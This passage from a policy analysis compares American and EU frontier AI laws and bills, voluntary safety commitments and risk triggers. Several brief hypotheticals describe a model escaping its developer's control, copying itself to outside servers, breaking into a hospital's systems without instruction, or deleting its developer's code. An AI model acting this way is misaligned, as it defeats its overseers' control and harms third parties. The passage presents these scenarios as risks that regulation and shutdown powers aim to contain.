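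### How SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists the subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. These include how the developer decides whether a capability could be catastrophic, what safeguards it applies, whether it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model's weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer decides what to promise on each subject. There is no official code of practice, and no official approves the frameworks.

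Suppose Birch, the invented developer with the dangerous model, is large enough to need a framework. In it, Birch promises that two outside laboratories will test whether each new model helps with pathogens before the model is released. Birch falls behind schedule and releases a model after only one laboratory has reported. Without SB 53, the broken promise would embarrass the company and might interest the Federal Trade Commission. Under SB 53, Birch has committed a violation by failing to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If Birch also announces that it followed its framework, the false statement is another violation.

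But Birch could lawfully have changed the promise, because the act lets a developer amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Birch could have reduced the number of laboratories to one on the day before the release, then published the change and the reason for it four weeks later. SB 53 therefore requires a company to keep its current promise or change it publicly, but doesn't require any particular level of safety.

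Publicity can still be a useful constraint, since journalists and rivals would notice a weaker framework. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing the act to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

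### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the final law. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

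The final version of the RAISE Act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services, but it drops the earlier prohibition on unreasonably risky releases. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a modest escalation based on a company's record. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

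Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it as one of three enacted state laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as AI literacy and workforce training (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier would have all the duties of the tiers below it.

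- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It must publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time it releases the model, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must register with the Under Secretary, publish a safety framework and comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year. Every three months, it must also report on catastrophic risks from its internal use of models.
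- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an "independent verification organization", a private assessor that the Under Secretary has licensed.

An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while the assessor judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months. The assessor's review is an important addition to the Californian approach, under which a company can fully comply with a weak framework. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, though developers would still choose their own risk thresholds.

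Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An exceptionally useful model could therefore pass with a level of risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one. In a safety case, by contrast, the developer has to keep risk within a limit however valuable the product is. Assessors under the bill would also have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic, and they may disagree widely.

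If the assessor finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the assessor then has seven days to give its opinion of the response. The bill penalises a developer that doesn't hire an assessor, denies it access or misrepresents the response, but its list of penalised violations doesn't include failing to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrections become mandatory. Without such rules, a developer could openly reject the advice and leave officials to decide whether the danger justified an emergency order.

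Each violation of the reporting, framework or assessment duties carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation. Failing to register costs a large developer $10,000 a day. The federal Attorney General can sue, as can state attorneys general who have opted in to the scheme.

The bill lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better algorithms made a dangerous capability possible with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover the models that used those algorithms. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate an individual model that falls below the EU's threshold.

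### One company in three tiers

Cedar, an invented company, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the past three years it has earned $15 million and spent $400 million on AI. Suppose the July version of the FRONTIER Act passed two years ago, so its initial deadlines are over.

Cedar is in the lowest tier. When it releases its model, it has to publish a report that gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. The report must also include the results of any risk assessments Cedar carried out under its framework. But the bill doesn't require a company of this size to have a framework, so Cedar may have no results to publish.

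Cedar grows, and its three-year totals reach $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending. On the first day of the next month, it becomes a large frontier developer and has 90 days to register, publish a framework and hire an auditor. It would still be well below the threshold in California's SB 53, which requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue in a single year.

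Later the totals reach $6 billion and $12 billion. Cedar is now a very large frontier developer and has 90 days to hire a licensed assessor, who can inspect its records and systems and question its staff. Cedar's duties have increased on two occasions, although its models may not have become more dangerous.

The opposite case is more worrying. If Cedar's first model had been able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, Cedar would still have been in the lowest tier, with no framework or auditor. High spending doesn't guarantee closer supervision either, because each upper tier also requires revenue. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier, unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

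In a statement supporting the bill, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that linking coverage to large investments in AI avoids uniform mandates and spares smaller innovators red tape. Size also roughly tracks danger as long as only the richest companies can build the most capable models. How long that will last depends partly on how well anyone can measure risk. But the bill uses size to decide both which companies can afford heavy duties and which ones need them.

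The fines don't rise with either size or danger. Suppose thieves copy the weights of Cedar's model, and Cedar reports the theft 40 days after learning of it. The report is 37 days late, so the maximum penalty for that violation is $37 million. That is more than twice Cedar's three-year revenue when it was in the lowest tier, but 0.6 percent of its three-year revenue in the highest. A court could impose less on the smaller company, since $37 million is only the maximum. Under the EU's limit, by contrast, the most Cedar could owe would rise with its turnover once that passed 500 million euros.

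Some parts of the bill do depend on risk. The assessor can report more often than every six months if the risks are severe or changing quickly, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment after an incident. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. However, only very large developers have assessors, so for other developers the bill addresses danger mainly through the emergency order.

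### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a frontier developer of any size, but only after finding that developing, releasing or internally using a particular model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Like SB 53, the bill sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in a specified way, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

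The order can apply to some or all of a model's uses. Officials could, for example, stop Cedar's model from answering questions about pathogens while leaving it available to programmers. An order doesn't require a violation, so a company that had done nothing wrong could receive one. It would lose sales but wouldn't pay a fine. The bill therefore separates restricting a dangerous model from punishing its developer, which would help preserve the cooperation that responsive regulation relies on.

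The Secretary first issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the order can come without warning. Suppose Cedar receives one on day 0:

1. By day 10, Cedar can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
2. If Cedar applies on day 10, the Secretary must decide by day 40.
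3. On day 45 the provisional order expires. The Secretary must issue a final order before then, supported by a written finding.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding each time.

In this example the Secretary has five days between the last date for a decision and the expiry of the order. If the Secretary misses that window, the same provisional order can't be issued again, because a second one needs materially different facts. Cedar can challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, so it could lose up to 45 days of business before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right. The time limits prevent a temporary halt from becoming permanent by default, but 45 days is a long time in an industry where several new models can appear within three months.

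The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day. If Cedar kept its model running for a week, the maximum would be $70 million, and an executive who deliberately allowed it could go to prison for up to ten years. This is the bill's clearest example of a penalty that rises with danger, because the higher penalty applies only after officials have decided that a model is dangerous.

The Secretary needs to know about a danger in time to use the emergency power. The power covers every frontier developer, but most of the reports that would reveal a danger come from larger ones. Officials could learn about a small company's model from an incident report, a member of the public or government testing, but they might not learn of a dangerous ability until somebody had used it.

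The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might have prevented the unpublished June directive against Anthropic. But it applies only when such a risk is the official's reason for acting, so a government that cited ordinary export control or foreign espionage might still be able to act under another law.

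### Which state laws would survive

The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could still have regulated how people use AI, protected children and set conditions for their own purchases.

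For developers, one federal rule would be simpler than three state laws with different deadlines. It would also be stricter than California's law because it adds audits, assessors and daily penalties. The argument against preemption is that the federal rule might later be weakened or go unenforced, and states could then do little about it. A federal floor would set common minimum duties and leave states free to demand more, but developers would lose some of the simplicity of a single rule.

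LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees on 23 July. The bill had three sponsors from each party. Trahan then turned to a revised version, and Targeted News Service carried her announcement of a new summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Independent organisations would still evaluate models and the government could still block dangerous ones, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

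### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, want such standards and published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day in November. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs objects that companies write their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and create emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported, but have not yet introduced the bill.

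Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. For instance, if a model broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital could have a claim against the developer even though nobody had told the model to do it.

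Under SB 53, a developer decides what counts as too dangerous and the state holds it to that decision, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government decide. This would remove the advantage a company gets from promising little, but its success would depend on whether officials can write sensible standards and hire people who can apply them.

The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow, limit the resources that go into building them, or maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. This is a more flexible response to recursive self-improvement than a statutory ban, because officials could set the limits after seeing more evidence. It would also give the agency great influence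 over the industry's pace, and companies would probably challenge how it used that power.

The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid because CAISI would need time to recruit evaluators and write standards. A legislature could reduce the gap by immediately applying simple duties, such as incident reporting.

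Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as Bengio proposed to the Security Council. It would rely less on government testing, because independent organisations would do the evaluations. Like the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, it would leave stronger state laws in place. Congress hasn't settled who should check developers' work, but the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

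### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It focuses on stopping a model once something has gone wrong. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems.

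These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to halt a model, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the whole system down. It is useful to impose this duty in advance because an order to stop achieves little if the developer can't carry it out. However, these controls wouldn't stop people from running a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

The Department of Homeland Security could then match its response to the threat by slowing a model down, reducing its capabilities, limiting who can use it, suspending its operations, or ordering a complete shutdown. Suppose criminals use a model to find weaknesses in hospital software. Officials might first limit the model's hacking abilities, then restrict it to known customers, and shut it down only if the attacks continued. If the model were copying itself onto outside servers, they could order a shutdown immediately.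 The bill's responses depend on the danger, whereas the steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid depend on how the company behaves.

Under the Kill Switch Act, companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, twice the FRONTIER Act's daily limits. The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as they stood in July, because the FRONTIER Act lets only the Secretary of Commerce impose emergency restrictions, while the Kill Switch Act gives similar powers to Homeland Security.

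### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators have discussed a broader legal duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' reporting on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

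The draft covers the most capable models, which Reuters attributes to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A duty of care is flexible, like the broad principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but a developer may not know what the duty requires until a regulator or court decides. Clear guidance or a code of practice could explain the requirements in advance, and would make the arrangement resemble the EU's.

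The negotiators disagreed over who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Unlike the newest House bills, the draft would override state AI laws. Cruz said in September that his committee might soon debate and amend a bill, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-month.

### The designs compared

The table gives each bill in the form described above, with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

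| Law or bill | Trigger | Main duties | Sanctions | Left to companies or voluntary documents | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model; upper tier presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation; upper tier adds testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | Methods, through the code of practice | In force; Commission can enforce since August |
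| SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million annual revenue | Reports from all; framework from large developers | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Most of the framework's content | In force |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million annual revenue for large developers | Framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Most of the framework's content | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
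| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and spending | Reports; then framework and audit; then licensed assessor | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an order | Risk thresholds and much of the framework | In committee; Trahan has revised it |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Framework, government testing and safety standards | Civil penalties, liability and blocked releases | Frameworks, within government standards | Discussion draft |
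| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing power and $500 million annual revenue | Ability to shut down; incident reports | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying a shutdown order | Choice of shutdown technology | Introduced in July |
| Senate draft | Most advanced capabilities | Duty of care | Blocked releases | Unsettled | No text published by mid-September |

The daily American penalties can add up to more than the European maximum if a violation lasts long enough. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation could cost a company $365 million under the FRONTIER Act. The European maximum would be 60 million euros for a company with an annual turnover of 2 billion euros, and 3 billion euros for one with a turnover of 100 billion. Daily penalties put more pressure on a company to stop a violation, while turnover-based penalties remain significant as companies grow. A law could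 use both, but these figures don't show whether either amount would change a large developer's behaviour.

None of the federal bills has become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

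## Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

Until Congress passes one of these bills, much of what American developers do about catastrophic risk depends on state law and their own promises. Researchers have checked several sets of those promises, mostly by comparing their wording with what the companies later published. This is a good way to check whether a document exists, but it reveals little about what happens inside a company.

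### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included having people inside and outside each company try to make its models misbehave, protecting the models' weights, and reporting publicly on what the models could and couldn't do.

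*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It scores each of the 16 companies on evidence from documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, companies satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent.

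A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, and just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scores therefore don't show that companies kept about half their promises. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was 17 percent, but a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.)

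High scores can also overstate how well companies keep a commitment. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that generate either and mostly got the points by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for these scores, because a reward only works if people know about it. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants customers would do that anyway.

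### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul are easier to check because the main one was to publish a document. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep its risks below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

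METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 signatories that have published a framework and six that haven't, among them Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. If those two also count as failures, eight of the 20 companies broke the promise, which is the number Zhang and colleagues give. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

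The deadline had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. But in February of that year, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

A company can also keep the promise to publish by publishing very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

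This standard is deliberately demanding, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write one of the frameworks it scored. A fairer benchmark is existing industry practice. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most developers could therefore promise much more without devising new provisions, although smaller companies may find it easier to make commitments they will never have to carry out.

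All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. This matters for compliance because if a company promises to stop when risk becomes "unacceptable" but never says what that means, nobody can show that it should have stopped.

Stelling and colleagues could identify a breach where a promise was specific. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. xAI's draft framework had also contained numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August.

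### The AI Safety Index and the Hiroshima reports

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades how responsibly AI developers behave. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. They used public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June, along with survey answers from five of the companies.

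| Company | Overall grade | Preparation for existential risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

These grades reflect experts' opinions of a company's practices, not whether it keeps its commitments. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so its F for safety frameworks doesn't reflect a broken promise. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

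The graders' outlook also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. These are good reasons not to make much of the difference between a C and a D. They have less bearing on the edition's most important finding, because anyone can check it against the documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold.

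The index also records whether companies take part in the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework. Participation is easy to verify but is weak evidence of how a company behaves. The OECD's first synthesis of the reports, which Perset and Fialho Esposito published in September 2025, drew on self-reported answers from 20 organisations. A developer could accurately describe its plan for handling an incident and then ignore it when one happened. A company that stays out of the framework hasn't broken a promise unless it had said it would take part.

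### How developers rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic made the clearest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version removed that language. The company had expected more capable models to need protection against theft by hostile states, but the new version made this a recommendation for the whole industry.

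Anthropic had also promised a full safety argument once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, but it dropped that promise. It kept only the higher of its two thresholds for automated research, roughly a model that could double the pace of AI progress.

The same revision added some duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must now publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that only its own staff use. It must also publish a list of safety goals and grade its progress on them. The safeguards already in place remained. GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were at first rather negative about the revision but came to see the reports and goals as valuable. They thought it better to admit that a promise was unrealistic than to leave it in the policy, though they worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse.

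They also note that the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals weren't matching them. But many people had read the pause as a firm promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepts that it was easy to get that impression.

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. Because that isn't a breach, a study that compared Anthropic's conduct with its current policy would find nothing wrong. This is a serious weakness of compliance studies, because a company can score well by weakening its promise to fit what it intends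 to do.

Google DeepMind's framework now covers more risks, including manipulation, misaligned models and models used internally, but it has also become less precise. Stelling and colleagues compared the second and third versions and found that the company had dropped the figure of twice the 2020–2024 rate from its definition of dangerously fast AI research. It had also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The company can now justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models.

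xAI's changes between February and August 2025 went mostly in one direction. The draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify the police. Neither company explained these changes. Stelling and colleagues allow that a company might be improving its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes, but without reasons an outsider can't tell.

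OpenAI's first framework committed it to having a team look for new kinds of risk and add them to its list, but that commitment later disappeared. Meta, by contrast, has explained in more detail how it identifies risks and has added provisions on loss of control. The Future of Life Institute observes that five of the large developers published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Legal requirements may therefore have prompted some of the tightening.

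Tying safeguards to what rivals do can lower standards for everyone, though it is understandable, since a developer that keeps a fixed threshold can lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose Birch and a competitor each have a framework that lets them release a model slightly riskier than the other's latest. Birch goes first, the competitor uses Birch's model as its new baseline, and Birch then does the same with the competitor's. If each release added 10 percent to the risk, the risk after ten releases would be about 2.6 times its starting level, although both companies had followed their frameworks every time.

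### Safeguards that no law required

Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that critics focus on documents and overlook what companies have built. In 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security. This was before California's SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could enforce its rules. Karnofsky says meeting the old policy took a lot of effort, which suggests the promise changed what the company did.

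Other developers have also gone beyond their legal duties. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing and regular reports on how it disrupts misuse of its models. Meta pays people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind has good tools for marking AI-generated content. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and in June 2026 publicly released a successor with safeguards.

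These safeguards are better evidence than a published policy, because they exist and cost money. But many also help a company sell its product. A bank is more likely to buy a model that doesn't leak data or help criminals, and a developer that limits a powerful model to selected customers can still charge them for it. The safeguards show that companies will spend money on safety, but most don't show that a company will give up a release or let a rival get ahead.

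In a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. A developer can evidently keep a limit it has set itself even when doing so is expensive. But this limit was about who uses a model and for what, and the company had already relaxed an earlier ban on military work, as had OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. When reporters later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a deadly air strike, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use hadn't crossed the company's red lines, but a promise about how customers use a product is worth less if the company can't see what they do with it.

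### What the chemical industry's programme showed

Other industries have longer records of voluntary commitments. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main American chemical trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. In its first years the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

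In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked. They compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using factories' reported releases of toxic chemicals, weighted by how harmful each chemical was. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members didn't improve faster than non-members after the programme began, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to other members.

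Later research complicates this. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that taking part in Responsible Care cut a plant's accidents by roughly two-thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on people elsewhere. If so, companies keep voluntary commitments better when breaking them would hurt the company itself.

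Frontier AI resembles the chemical industry in that one company's disaster could damage the whole industry. Some accidents, such as a model deleting its developer's own code, would also hurt the developer directly. But if a model helped someone start an epidemic, nearly all the victims would be outsiders, which is closer to the pollution case. AI developers also compete more on speed than chemical companies do, so a delay for safety probably hurts them more. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so they can watch one another more easily than hundreds of companies could.

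The biggest difference between the chemical and AI industries is in the data available. King and Lenox could compare companies because a 1986 federal law required factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. AI has no equivalent public record of near misses, failed safeguards or dangerous test results. The chemical study is a good reason not to treat membership of a voluntary programme as proof of good conduct, but we can't use it to estimate how often AI developers break their promises. Nobody is likely to find that out without some mandatory reporting.

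### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depended on many well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first, and none of the proposals settled what would start or end a pause.

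American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down together. A company may slow down on its own, but the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreeing to produce less is a classic example. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and the Court left any exception to Congress.

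Publicly supporting a slowdown is different from agreeing to one. Executives who each say they would slow down if others did may only be stating opinions, though a court can consider public statements along with other evidence of an agreement. Even a small chance of a lawsuit could make company lawyers more cautious about what executives say to one another.

Companies face less legal risk when they share warnings about dangerous flaws or develop common tests, because doing so restricts competition much less than an agreement to stop training.

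Antitrust law makes it harder to solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause, because a developer that arranges for its rivals to stop too may be taken to court. A statute requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would avoid this risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

### What would count as keeping an expensive promise

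To show that voluntary commitments hold even when keeping them hurts the company, researchers would need a case in which a company lost something important by keeping one. The company would first have to publish a measurable threshold and the safeguard required for any model that crosses it. Outside testers would later find that its model had crossed the threshold before the safeguard was ready, while a rival was already selling a comparable model. The company would then hold its model back until the testers confirmed that the safeguard worked.

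Suppose Birch, an AI company, has promised not to release a model that helps novices with pathogens until its filters stop all but one in 10,000 dangerous requests. The filters on its new model miss one in 200, and fixing them will take six months and cost $300 million in lost sales. If Birch waits, it has kept its promise. If it changes the limit to one in 200 and releases the model the next day, it has complied with its current framework but abandoned the original promise. Researchers should therefore judge a company by the version of its framework that was in force when it began training the model.

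The company would also have to act without a government forcing it to. OpenAI's announcement that it had paused training its most capable models wouldn't qualify, because it came after Florida had asked a judge to restrict the company. One clear case would prove that a developer can keep an expensive promise. To show that governments can rely on such promises, several developers would have to keep them repeatedly, including some that were short of money or behind their rivals. Outsiders would also need a record of every time a model crossed a threshold, so that companies couldn't publicise only the promises they kept.

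## Can risk be measured well enough to set the tier?

Voluntary commitments and laws both have to specify which models they cover. A law that scales duties with risk uses a trigger, a measured fact that places a model or its developer in a tier. Legislators have used or proposed four triggers: training compute, the developer's revenue and spending, the capabilities a model shows in tests, and incidents. A good trigger would track danger closely, cost little to measure, be hard to evade, and let a company know in advance which rules apply to it. Each of the four falls short on different criteria.

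### Training compute

Belfield argues that compute is attractive mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, adds that outsiders can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. It suggests asking for two estimates, one based on the chips and how heavily they were used, the other on the model's architecture. If the two disagreed, or a model performed unusually well for its reported compute, the regulator would investigate.

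Compute is a much weaker guide to danger. More compute makes a model better at predicting text, but Erben and colleagues report that it is only weakly related to average performance across many tasks, and not reliably related to performance on any single task. Two models with the same compute can therefore differ greatly in how much they help someone make a pathogen.

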